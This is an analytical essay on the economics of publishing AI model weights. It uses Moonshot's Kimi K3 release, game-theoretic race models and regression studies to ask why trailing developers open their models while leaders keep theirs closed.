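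A developer that publishes its weights can reach more users than its own computers could serve. Moonshot, for example, could not serve everyone who wanted to subscribe to Kimi K3. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that the company opened hosted access in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July. According to TechNode (2026), Moonshot said that requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its computers close to their limit. It reserved its remaining capacity for existing subscribers.

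Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, which let other companies serve the customers it had turned away. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Willison (2026) found that by the day of the release, seven hosts were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and hosts.

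Moonshot had promised the weights when it launched the model, so the shortage did not cause the release. But the shortage can't have been a complete surprise. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) had already reported tight capacity in March, when some business customers were offering tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepaid guarantees to get priority.

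A shortage of capacity can reverse the result in the last column of the table. Suppose the follower has caught up with the leader but can serve only a third of its customers. Withholding the model now brings in $160 million ($100 million in fees and $60 million from the complement), while publishing it still brings in $210 million, so the follower publishes.

This assumes that the company can't easily get more chips and doesn't want to raise its prices. A company with too many customers would normally do one or the other. US export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get chips, and Chan says that limited computing power makes publishing weights more attractive to them. Higher prices would bring in more money from the same computers, but would drive away the users Moonshot was trying to win from better-known rivals.

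Catching up does not weaken this motive, because a better model attracts more demand and worsens the chip shortage unless the developer's supply also grows. A leader with plenty of chips does not have this reason to publish.

### Wary customers and new staff

Some customers won't send their data to a developer's servers at any price. Gizmodo notes that businesses and governments often prefer open models because they can keep data on their own machines. Customers object more strongly when the developer is in a country they distrust. The technology newsletter Interconnected (separate from Lambert's Interconnects) gives this as one reason for Moonshot to publish its weights, since some companies would not let sensitive data reach systems under Chinese control.

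Publishing the weights removes only part of the distrust. A customer who runs Kimi K3 on its own computers controls where its data goes but still can't see what Moonshot trained the model on. James Landay of Stanford made this point to Scientific American and advised organisations to be cautious about models whose origins they cannot examine.

Catching up does little to remove this motive, because a bank that distrusts Chinese servers will probably still distrust them if the model improves. But if the developer had the best model, some of these customers would accept its hosted service rather than use a weaker model. A trusted American leader has less to gain from releasing its weights.

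Publishing a model's weights can also bring attention to an unknown company. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and according to Interconnected, the model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish later ones. Few people in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began using its open models. This benefit shrinks once the developer is well known. By the time Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot was on the front page of the *New York Times* and had more customers than it could serve.

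Visibility also helps with recruitment. Lerner and Tirole observed that outsiders can see who did what on an open project, so programmers can build a reputation beyond their own company. Employers worry that rivals will poach staff who become well known, but the chance to become well known also attracts good people. A trailing AI developer needs this attraction more than a leader, which can offer researchers work on the strongest models. The motive probably weakens as a developer catches up and its staff, who now know how to build a frontier model, become more attractive to rivals.

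### Learning from other people's work

Open-source software improves when users send in corrections, but AI models rarely improve this way. A programmer can rewrite one part of Linux and the project's leaders can add it to the next version, but a model's weights have no separate parts that volunteers can improve and hand back. People who fine-tune a published model produce new versions of it and leave the original unchanged. Habibi (2025), who studied why developers open their models, adds that the cost of training limits what outsiders can contribute.

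Even ordinary software doesn't always attract help. Netscape published part of the code for its web browser in 1998 and received about two dozen contributions from outside developers in the first year. Lerner and Tirole blame the program's interdependent parts, which made it hard to work on one alone. They also think programmers distrusted Netscape's licence, which at first allowed the company to turn their work into a proprietary product.

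A developer that gives away a model can use outsiders' work on it to improve the next one. It can copy successful fine-tuning methods, collect reports of failures and train on data that others publish. Jamison and Yu estimate that having a hundred more developers build on a model was associated with a 0.05 increase in the quality of its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the typical model scored 0.17.

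That would be a large benefit, but the estimate is based on 62 pairs of successive models from five companies and only narrowly passes a weak statistical test. A company that is improving quickly may also attract more outside developers and build a better next model without learning anything from them.

Jamison and Yu also estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and they conclude that developers publish mainly to benefit later models. That conclusion depends partly on their method, which attributes whatever current income can't explain to future gains. A developer that published for political reasons, or because its investors wanted attention, could look the same in their data.

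*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way use today can help a developer later. Businesses that adapt a model get better at working with it, which gives them a reason to stay with the same developer. Openness makes this adaptation cheaper, but it can also make a competitor's model easier to use.

Learning from outsiders seems to get harder as models improve. Among weak models in Jamison and Yu's data, the more open ones had more people building on them. This association shrank as quality rose and turned negative for the strongest models, those above about 0.43 on the same scale. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models need more computing power than most outside developers have. Kimi K3 is an extreme case, since few outside developers have the hardware to run it. A developer near the frontier also reveals more to its rivals when it releases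 a model, and has less to learn from them.

### Costs that recur and hosts that don't pay

The classic economic models of software mostly leave out the cost of development. Economides and Katsamakas assume that copies are free to make, and they ignore fixed costs because they don't ask whether companies enter or leave the market. But every answer from an AI model uses computing power, and a developer has to pay for a new model every few months to stay close to the frontier. Moonshot published three Kimi models between January and July 2026.

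Publishing a model can earn the follower more than withholding it and still not cover the cost of training the next one. In the middle column of the table, the follower earns $112 million by publishing and $100 million by withholding. If its next model costs $150 million to train, neither amount is enough, and the follower would need the rest from investors, a government or another part of the business.

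Hosts can also collect money that would otherwise go to the developer. Before Kimi K3, a cloud company could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without a deal with Moonshot. Users also pay little for open models. Research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, described in ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*, found that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue on OpenRouter. Open models therefore bring in about a sixth as much money as closed ones for the same amount of use, and their developers have to share that money with other hosts. A Mozilla report discussed in Tech Policy Press gives open models a larger share of use, about a third, but also only 4% of the money.

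Moonshot AI responded by changing its terms. Its Kimi K3 licence lets anyone use the model internally for free. Any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must reach a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. According to Interconnected, this threshold is so low that it covers almost every cloud company that resells models.

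Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from Kimi K3. The talks were at an early stage, but Outlook Business reported that some smaller cloud companies had already signed revenue-sharing deals.

Terms like these make publishing worthwhile for longer. Suppose hosts in the example collect all the fees the developer loses and pay back 30% of them. A follower close behind the leader then earns about $126 million by publishing, which is $26 million more than by withholding. Before the deal, publishing earned it only $12 million more. Once the follower is level with the leader, it earns less by publishing even with the deal, $282 million compared with $360 million by withholding.

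The licence could also hurt Moonshot. Interconnected points out that the US government may struggle to stop American companies from downloading free weights, but could more easily block a contract with a Chinese company. Hosts that need such a contract could then lose the right to sell Kimi K3, and Moonshot would lose some of the extra capacity it gained by publishing the weights.

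## Does game theory predict that followers open and leaders close?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It predicts that followers will publish and leaders will withhold, but only if leaders learn little from followers' releases and followers learn a lot from leaders'.

The company in the invented profit table above ignored what its release would do for its rivals' research. Habibi and Jamison and Yu have also modelled a developer's decision to publish, but Mladenovic and colleagues focus on the race between developers.

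### A race in which only the lead counts

Mladenovic and colleagues give each developer a position, a single number for how far its research has got. A developer that opens its model moves up, thanks to outside help and a better reputation. Its rivals move up too, because they can study what it published and build on it. Developer i ends up at

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

Here dᵢ is developer i's standing if everyone stays closed, and aᵢ is 1 if i releases its weights and 0 if it doesn't. δᵢ is i's gain from its own release, Δⱼᵢ is i's gain from rival j's release, and the sum runs over all of i's rivals.

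Each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, so its payoff is

uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest position among i's rivals)

A follower's payoff is negative, and it gains by making the number less negative.

These two lines give the rule for opening. If developer i opens, its own position rises by δᵢ whatever the others do, and the top position among its rivals rises by some amount R. Its payoff therefore changes by δᵢ − R, so it should open when δᵢ > R. The rival in the top position may be a different company after the release than before it.

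### Three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C stand at 100, 80 and 60, and each would gain 5 points by opening. C is too far behind to matter for now. The table shows the payoffs to A and B from staying closed and from opening, if the other developers stay closed.

| Who opens, and what the best rival gains | Payoff if closed | Payoff if open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at 80, A gains 1 | 80 − 100 = −20 | 85 − 101 = −16 | +4 |
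| A at 100, B (at 80) gains 8 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 105 − 88 = 17 | −3 |
| B at 99, A gains 6 | 99 − 100 = −1 | 104 − 106 = −2 | −1 |
| B at 99, A gains 1 | 99 − 100 = −1 | 104 − 101 = 3 | +4 |
| B at 80, A gains 6 | 80 − 100 = −20 | 85 − 106 = −21 | −1 |
| A at 100, B (at 80) gains 3 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 105 − 83 = 22 | +2 |

Whether B gains by opening depends on how much its release lifts A, not on B's starting position. If the release lifts A by 1 point, B gains 4 points, whether it starts at 80 or 99. If the release lifts A by 6, B loses a point from either position. B's starting position counts the same whether it opens or not, so it cancels out. A's does too, and A would publish its leading model if B gained only 3 points from it.

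Rank therefore matters only if it affects how much rivals learn. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that it does. They consider it reasonable that a weak developer's release would do little to help the leaders. Their prediction that followers will open their models depends on this assumption as much as on the mathematics.

The assumption is plausible when the gap is wide. If A publishes its weights, B can drop its own model and start from A's, which could lift B by as much as 20 points. If B publishes, A gets a worse model than the one it has, though it might still learn something, such as a cheaper way to train.

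In a close race the assumption is much weaker. With B at 99, copying A's model gives B 1 point. If A's methods are worth another 2, B gains 3. That is less than the 5 A gets from opening, so A should publish. A real leader probably wouldn't, because it would also lose access fees. In a close race, leaders probably withhold weights more to protect revenue than out of fear of what rivals would learn.

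### When nobody gains by changing course

So far one developer has moved while the others stayed put. To find a stable outcome, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone. Suppose A's release would lift each rival by 8, while a release by B or C would lift each rival by 1. In equilibrium, A stays closed and both followers open:

- A stands at 102 and leads B by 16. If A opened as well, its lead would shrink to 13.
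- B stands at 86 and trails A by 16. If B closed, it would trail by 20.
- C stands at 66 and trails A by 36. If C closed, it would trail by 40.

The argument for a permanent gap requires this pattern. It is also stable in the stronger sense of "permanent", since no developer wants to change its own policy. A would prefer its rivals to stay closed, because their releases cut its lead from 20 to 16, but it can't stop them.

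The choices are easy to work out here because each developer has the same best option whatever the others do. In general, a developer should always open if it would gain more than any rival would learn, and stay closed if it would gain less than every rival would learn. Between these limits, the answer can depend on which rival is best. Suppose A's release lifts B by 2 points and C by 27. C jumps from 60 to 87 and overtakes B, so the score of A's best rival rises by 7, from 80 to 87. A gains only 5, so its lead shrinks by 2.

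A could do better by opening partway. Mladenovic and colleagues extend the model to let developers choose any degree of openness from 0 to 1, with gains proportional to openness, and they count publishing weights alone as partial openness. If A opens 80%, it gains 4 points and reaches 104, while B and C both reach 81.6. A then leads by 22.4, compared with 20 if it stays closed and 18 if it opens fully. Beyond 80%, C becomes the best rival and gains more than A from each further step, so A's lead shrinks.

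Real developers can choose which parts of their work to publish. Weights are useful mainly to people who want to run or adapt the AI model, while a detailed account of the training methods is more useful to rivals. A follower close to the frontier could publish the weights and keep the methods secret. The game-theoretic model can't represent this choice, because it puts all kinds of openness on one scale and fixes the ratio between what the developer gains and what each rival gains.

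### Customers who learn one model well

A developer can also lose customers by opening its model. Xu and colleagues study this with a two-period model in the November 2026 version of their paper. In the first period, one developer, the incumbent, is the only seller. It sets a fee and decides how open to be, and a business customer adapts its AI model into a product. In the second, a new developer, the entrant, offers a rival AI model, and the customer chooses between them.

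Openness brings the incumbent more use and more fees, but it also makes leaving easier, because the customer can reuse published tools for preparing data and testing results when adapting the entrant's model. The know-how the customer gains from using the incumbent's model makes leaving harder, because in the basic version of the theory it doesn't help with any other model.

If both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the customer stays when

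kQ ≥ η

where η is how open the incumbent was, Q is how much the customer used its model, and k is how quickly use turns into know-how. Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent has three strategies worth considering, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which openness can run from 0 to 1.5 and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5.

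| k | Best strategy | Fee in period 1 | Openness in period 1 | Model used in period 2 | Incumbent's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant's | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent's | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent's | 9.0 |

Under Harvest, the incumbent expects to lose the customer, so it earns what it can first by opening fully to encourage use and charging the high fee. Once k passes 0.192, the customer's experience is valuable enough that the incumbent tries to keep the customer. Under Defend, it still charges the high fee but shares much less, so that the entrant's model stays expensive to adapt. It accepts less use in the first period in return for revenue in the second.

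Above 0.237 the incumbent chooses Dominate. It cuts the fee, so the customer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of know-how that it would lose by leaving. The incumbent can then be nearly four times as open as under Defend without losing the customer. A very strong incumbent may therefore still choose openness, but never complete openness, because at 1.5 the customer would leave.

"Strong" here refers to the incumbent's hold over its customers. Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable, so their incumbent need not have the best model. Their measure of openness also includes documentation and tools, so a company could score fairly well without letting anyone download its weights. The customer in their model also can't run published weights itself or buy access from another host. Dominate is therefore weak evidence that a leader like OpenAI or Anthropic would ever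 publish its best weights.

Dominate is also fragile if some of the customer's experience carries over to the entrant's model, a case Xu and colleagues consider in an extension. In their example, Dominate disappears once the learning rate for the entrant's model passes about 0.018, while the rate for the incumbent's own model can be as high as 0.267. Businesses that already switch between models every few months probably carry over more experience than that.

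In another extension, the entrant must pay to enter the market, and the incumbent may limit its openness to keep the entrant out, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Exclude. With an entry cost of 5 in the same example, an openness of 0.78 is just low enough to make entry unprofitable. The incumbent can then charge the high fee in the second period too, and at k = 0.15 it earns about 16 in total, twice what it earns under Harvest. Leaders can't use Exclude against DeepSeek or Moonshot, which are already in the market, but it gives them a reason to withhold information that would help new companies start.

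Harvest and Defend matter most for followers. A developer does best by opening its weights when customers can easily leave, but may do better by closing them once customers have begun to depend on it. A follower could therefore stop publishing its weights even if it gets no closer to the frontier.

### If second place pays

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that the winner takes all, so B's payoff depends only on its distance from A, even if C overtakes B. If B's release lifts A by 1 and C by 30, C reaches 90 and passes B, which stands at 85, but B's payoff still improves by 4.

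Actual revenue is less one-sided, and a developer can earn a lot without leading. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), three developers each held more than 5% of paid revenue throughout the last year of its sample. Anthropic had the highest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, but its share ranged from a third to two thirds, and the leader changed eleven times.

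Followers have less reason to release their weights if second place is worth having. Suppose B wants to be as far as possible ahead of its average rival, and a release would lift B by 5 points, A by 1 and C by 12. B's rivals would gain 6.5 points on average, more than B itself, so B stays closed. Under the winner-takes-all payoff, B would release the weights. The difference matters for Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek because each can build on what the others publish.

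But a release can also set a leader back by taking its customers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points to evidence from one marketplace, where the split between open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and capabilities. Suppose B stands at 99 and A gains 6 points by learning from B's release, but loses revenue that would have paid for 2 points of research. A's net gain is 4, less than B's 5, so B should publish after all.

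These two corrections have opposite effects, and which is larger for a given follower depends on whom the users of its free model would otherwise have paid. Publishing looks better than in the basic model if they would have paid the leader, and worse if they would have paid the follower itself or another follower.

### Guessing, waiting and releasing again

Every developer in these models knows exactly what a release would be worth to itself and to its rivals. Moonshot can't know how much OpenAI would learn from a Kimi model, and may not know how much it would gain itself. Mladenovic and colleagues warn that their results are "highly sensitive to the accuracy of all parameters", and suggest next studying developers that are unsure of the benefits.

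Uncertainty matters more when a decision is irreversible. Suppose B would gain 5 points from publishing its weights and thinks A is equally likely to gain 1 or 8. On average B would gain half a point more than A, so publishing now is better than never publishing. But if B could learn A's gain by waiting, it would publish only if that gain were 1. B would then gain 4 points on A half the time, or 2 on average, four times its average gain on A from publishing now.

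But a model that is close to the frontier today may be ordinary in six months, and fewer people will then want to download it. A short delay could still capture some of the benefit of waiting. A developer that offers hosted access first can learn how much customers will pay before it gives the model away. Moonshot and Z.ai offered hosted access to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, though they may have had other reasons for doing so.

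In the models, each developer also chooses whether to be open only once, or at most twice. Real developers choose again with every new model, and each release changes their positions before the next choice. If B gains 4 points on A with every release and nothing else changes, B catches up after five releases. By then, B's models will probably contain more that A doesn't already know. Publishing can therefore help a follower advance until it no longer wants to publish. The open frontier would then depend on C or some other developer being near enough to take B's place.

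A repeated race may not settle into any stable pattern. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* models two evenly matched developers that choose how often to release new models. When a release costs between 1% and 3% of their annual revenue, their best responses cycle, with each developer's change of schedule giving the other a reason to change its own. That result doesn't cover openness, but decisions about openness could cycle in the same way. If they did, one follower's return to closed models would be weak evidence about the long run.

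### Who pays for misuse?

Neither Mladenovic and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues include the harm that people might do with a published model. Commey writes a private developer's payoff as

U = π − χJ

where π is profit, J is the harm that follows from the release, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears. It might bear harm through lawsuits, fines, a damaged reputation or its own conscience.

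The hypothetical follower in the earlier profit table earned $12 million a year more by publishing when it was close behind the leader. Suppose publishing also caused an extra $500 million of harm a year. If the company bears 2% of this, the cost is $10 million and it still publishes. If it bears 3%, the cost is $15 million and it withholds. A small change in liability could therefore change the decision of a developer that expects similar profits either way, but would make little difference to one like Nvidia, which has billions to gain from selling chips.

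Potential harm probably gives leaders another reason to stay closed, and a stronger one than it gives followers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can either release a new model to everyone or keep attackers one generation behind by giving it to defenders first. It compares five models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and finds that welfare depends on the capability gap between attackers and defenders rather than on how capable the models are. If a leader published its best model at launch, attackers would get it at the same time as defenders. By the time a follower publishes an equally strong model, defenders may have had months to use the leader's.

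A follower can still do harm by publishing the strongest model that anyone can download. That release adds more to what attackers have than a similar model published a month later. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, the best followers would pay the most, and the argument for a permanent gap relies on those followers.

### What the law counts as open

Governments can change these payoffs by treating open models more leniently, but the effect depends on how they define "open". *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but not if the developer makes money from them. Singapore's framework calls for open-source developers to provide all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model from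 scratch. A US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, mentions a possible exemption for open-source models without defining the term. Many companies call a model open source if they publish the weights, even when they restrict commercial use.

Kimi K3 would count as open under that last definition but not under Singapore's, because nobody outside Moonshot can see the training data. Moonshot's plan to collect fees from large hosts could also disqualify it from the European exemption.

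Qiu and colleagues model a developer that chooses its openness on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator sets a threshold, T, and any developer below it pays a penalty, p, which represents the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from. A closed developer gets a share, s, of the revenue that a business customer earns with its model. As the developer becomes more open, it gives up this revenue in exchange for a gain in reputation, e, and spends more on documentation and safety work, but it saves hosting costs, h, because users run the model themselves.

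If we ignore any improvements the customer makes and write V for the model's performance, opening just far enough to qualify beats staying closed when

p > T × V × (1 + s − e − h)

The 1 is the cost of preparing the release. The table's values for reputation (0.15) and hosting (0.01) come from one of the paper's examples, and the table assumes that the developer gets half the revenue.

| | Lenient definition (T = 0.25) | Strict definition (T = 0.9) |
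|---|---|---|
| Weak model (V = 1) | Opens if the penalty is above 0.34 | Never opens, and leaves the market if the penalty is above 0.49 |
| Strong model (V = 5) | Opens if the penalty is above 1.68 | Never opens, and leaves the market if the penalty is above 2.45 |

With a penalty of 0.4, the developer of the weak model opens it under the lenient definition, but only as far as the law requires. Under the strict definition, it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. The developer of the strong model does the same under both definitions. A uniform penalty therefore pushes weaker developers towards openness but doesn't change what the leaders do, which reinforces the pattern of open followers and closed leaders. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty to the model's performance or operating costs, so that the strongest developers can't treat it as an ordinary business expense.

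Even without any penalty, developers in this game-theoretic model tend to close their AI models as they improve, because they can earn enough from subscriptions and licences without outside help. The game has no rival developers, so this result depends on how good an AI model is, not on its rank. Taken literally, it implies that followers will stop publishing weights once their models reach the level at which today's leaders closed theirs. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI did not publish. It makes more sense to treat performance in the game as relative to what customers can get elsewhere, since an AI model that would have earned a lot in 2023 might earn very little now.

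A government could also require openness. Xu and colleagues find that an incumbent forced to open fully can no longer keep its customer, so it stops charging a low fee to build loyalty. In their example with k = 0.25, the first-period fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the customer's use of the model falls from 5.1 to 3.1 even though the model is easier to adapt. Second-period use rises from 12.9 to 14.1 because the customer moves to the entrant and benefits from everything the incumbent had to publish.

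## Do data on past releases fit the prediction?

Data on past releases fit part of the prediction. The further a model was ahead of the best open one, the less likely its developer was to release its weights, and the models that were released have tended to trail the frontier. The evidence that companies release weights because they are behind is much weaker.

### Faster growth or revenue now

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats publishing a language model as a trade-off between faster growth and immediate revenue. Outsiders work on a published model, so the technology improves sooner, but the company gives up revenue it could earn now by selling access. Publishing is worthwhile when the extra growth is worth more to the company than that revenue.

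In Habibi's simulations, companies become more likely to publish as they get bigger, up to a point, and then less likely. Size here means the company's share of all the applications that could use the model. A calculation much simpler than Habibi's, with invented numbers, shows how this inverted U can arise. Suppose a company owns a share s of the applications and outsiders own the rest. After a release, outsiders improve the technology in proportion to their share, 1 − s, and the company benefits in proportion to its own. It also loses the fees those outsiders would have paid. If the growth is worth up to 100 and the fees up to 20, the company's net gain from publishing is

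(1 − s) × (100s − 20)

A company with 10% of the applications loses 9 by publishing, because it has few products that would benefit from a better model. One with 60% gains 16, which is the maximum. One with 95% gains less than 4, because hardly any outsiders are left to help it.

The interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* who doubted that startups gain from openness gave much the same reason as Habibi gives for the low end of the curve. But Moonshot and DeepSeek have both published models close to the frontier, even though they own far fewer applications than Google or Microsoft. They may gain in ways this trade-off leaves out, such as reaching customers who distrust their servers. Habibi also leaves competition between developers to future work, so the model doesn't distinguish leaders from followers.

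Habibi's study of Meta's Llama supports the idea that openness speeds up research. After Meta opened the model, research-related contributions rose by an estimated 40% to 140%. Interest in language models was growing quickly anyway, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from openness. Outsiders also got access in stages. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, someone leaked the weights on 3 March, and Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download on 18 July.

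More outside research doesn't necessarily help the company that published the model, either, because its rivals can use the same research.

### Eighty-six models

Habibi also compared 86 published and unpublished language models to see which characteristics were associated with publication. The main one was a model's lead over the best open model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Each extra point of lead was associated with a chance of publication 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points lower.

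Models from large technology companies were 21 percentage points more likely to be open than comparable models from other developers. A large technology company's model with a 20-point lead was therefore about as likely to be open as another company's model with no lead. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish weights than other developers.

A model's MMLU score made almost no difference to whether its weights were released once Habibi accounted for its lead. This fits a commercial motive for withholding better than a safety motive, because a lead over free models lets a developer charge more, whereas a model's dangers depend on what it can do. The evidence is weak, though, because high scores and large leads tend to go together, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 86 models. Also, few models of that period were capable enough to raise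 the safety worries that leaders cite now.

These figures are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A company that plans to release a model's weights may spend less on training it, so the model ends up with a smaller lead. A company may also apply one policy to all its models, so the 86 models are not 86 separate decisions. This matters most for the large technology companies, because that group contains only Google, Meta and Microsoft. Meta's policy during the Llama years could account for much of the 21 points.

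The sample is also old. Habibi's paper is dated two days after DeepSeek published R1, so it predates nearly all the Chinese releases that now make up the open frontier. The best models now score so close to the maximum on MMLU that a ten-point lead over a good open model is no longer possible. Repeating the study would require a harder test, and a point on that test would not be equivalent to a point on MMLU.

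Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has more recent figures on what developers publish, but they don't replace Habibi's because they don't relate each release decision to the model's lead. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 and made it open source for only four, so many of those who published weights still withheld their training code.

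### Ahead of whom?

The argument for a permanent gap is about a developer's rank in the race, but Habibi measured a model's lead over the best open model. On any one day, both measures put developers in the same order. If a leader's model scores 90, a follower's scores 85 and the best open model scores 80, the leader is ahead of the open model by 10 and the follower by 5. By Habibi's estimate, the leader is then about 5 percentage points less likely than the follower to publish its model. The argument predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is too small to explain why leaders almost never publish their best models and followers often do.

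A developer's lead can change over time even if its rank doesn't. If a third developer publishes a model that scores 85, the leader's lead falls to 5 and the follower's to zero. Both become about 5 percentage points more likely to publish, though their ranks stay the same.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* measures how far each new model was behind the best model available, open or closed, which matters more for the argument. It covers 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and August 2025, and scores them by how often people preferred their answers in blind comparisons. The open models tended to be further behind at release than the closed ones.

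This fits the prediction that developers withhold their strongest models. It is weaker evidence about followers, because some of the open models are lesser ones that Google and OpenAI released while keeping their best closed. Such releases would put open models further behind on average even if followers gained nothing by publishing. The sample also omits Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the followers the argument now depends on.

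### Releases may sustain one another

If a company's lead over open models affects whether it releases its weights, each release leaves the next company with less to lose by releasing its own. This is an inference from Habibi's regression, which did not measure how one company's release affects another's.

Suppose a follower has a model worth $80 a month to a customer, and the best free model is worth $70. The follower can charge at most $10 a month, so it gives up at most that much per customer by publishing. If another company publishes a model worth $80, the follower can no longer charge anything, so it loses no fees by publishing its own.

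The same reasoning implies that if every follower stops publishing its models, each could become less willing to resume. As models improve, a follower may soon have a closed model worth $95 while the best free one is still worth $70. Publishing it would then cost the follower $25 per customer, and that cost would grow the longer they all held back.

Habibi estimates that this feedback is weak as long as there are several followers. The table is based on the assumptions that followers decide independently and that each has a 60% chance of publishing its model when it is level with the best open one. The chance is assumed to fall by one percentage point for every point by which the follower's model leads. The 60% is an invented figure.

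| Lead over the best open model | Chance that a given follower publishes | Chance that at least one of two publishes | Chance that at least one of five publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 points | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 30 points | 30% | 51% | 83% |

With five followers, even a 30-point lead leaves a good chance that one of them publishes, and that release cuts the lead for all the others. With two followers, the chance is about even. The risk that every follower withholds its weights is therefore higher when few companies can still train a strong model. It is also higher when one cause, such as a government order, affects them all, because five companies under the same order would make the same choice.

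Competition for attention could also limit a retreat from open releases. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Developers that don't keep releasing soon lose users to those that do. A company gives up less in fees by publishing when many others do too, but it also gets less attention than it would if most of them stopped.

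Fees may also depend less on the best free model than the $80 example assumes. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that open models in Nagle and Yue's research reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release, yet closed models cost users six times as much on average. Customers seem to pay for more than capability, perhaps reliability or a familiar name. A well-known follower could therefore lose a lot of income by releasing its weights, even if another developer had already released a model almost as good.

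### What happened after R1

DeepSeek's publication of R1 seems to have led to other releases over the following year. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent, two other large Chinese companies, increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes Baidu's move away from a closed strategy, and Moonshot and the developer MiniMax made similar changes.

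R1 narrowed other companies' lead over the best open model, so by the reasoning above they gave up less by publishing. But R1 could also have encouraged releases in other ways. Companies could distil it or train it further, which gave more of them a good model to publish. They also saw how much attention DeepSeek got. Hugging Face itself thinks Chinese companies moved in the same direction because they faced similar constraints in computing power, cost and regulation.

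The release counts are also weak evidence about the frontier, because they combine a company's strongest models with small ones and variants. R1 reduced the American leaders' advantage over open models too, but they still kept their best models closed. With a smaller lead, a company may lose less by publishing its weights but still not gain enough to make it worthwhile.

### How open is an open model?

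Jamison and Yu tested a related prediction on newer data from 95 open-weight models by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They gave each model an openness score from 0 to 1, which is the average of six marks: weights, licence, training data, architecture, how easily others can fine-tune the model, and how easily they can run it. Every model gets full marks for weights, so the scores differ only because of the other five marks.

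They then counted how many developers built on each model every month. For a model of quality q, also measured from 0 to 1, they estimate the effect of openness on adoption as

6.453 − 14.923 × q

This is the change in the logarithm of the model's relative share of developers when openness rises from 0 to 1. "Relative" means compared with the share of developers who build on none of these models. Replacing a non-commercial licence with a permissive one raises openness by a sixth of that scale, which would nearly double the relative share of a model of median quality (0.169). The effect falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43 (6.453 ÷ 14.923). For the best model in the data, with a quality of 0.575, the same change would reduce the relative share by about 30%.

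A more permissive licence seems unlikely to drive people away, so the count of adopters may be misleading. It includes people who build new versions of a model but not those who only use it through a host. Strong models tend to be large and expensive to fine-tune, so a popular one could have many users but few adapted versions.

The figure of 0.43 is also uncertain. Jamison and Yu assume that the effect of openness changes linearly with model quality, and most of their data come from models well below 0.43. The effect would reach zero at 0.54 if the slope were one standard error flatter, and at 0.36 if it were one standard error steeper.

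Jamison and Yu also find that openness declines as models get closer to the frontier, as the prediction requires. Some of this decline could come from their scoring, which gives a model lower marks for fine-tuning and running if it needs a lot of hardware. A larger model can therefore score lower than a smaller one with the same licence and documents, and larger models are often stronger. Some of the marks also look wrong. R1 gets only half marks for its licence, although DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which should get full marks under the scoring rules.

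### Paying now for a better model later

Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They had no accounts showing what openness cost any developer, so they inferred those costs from the developers' choices.

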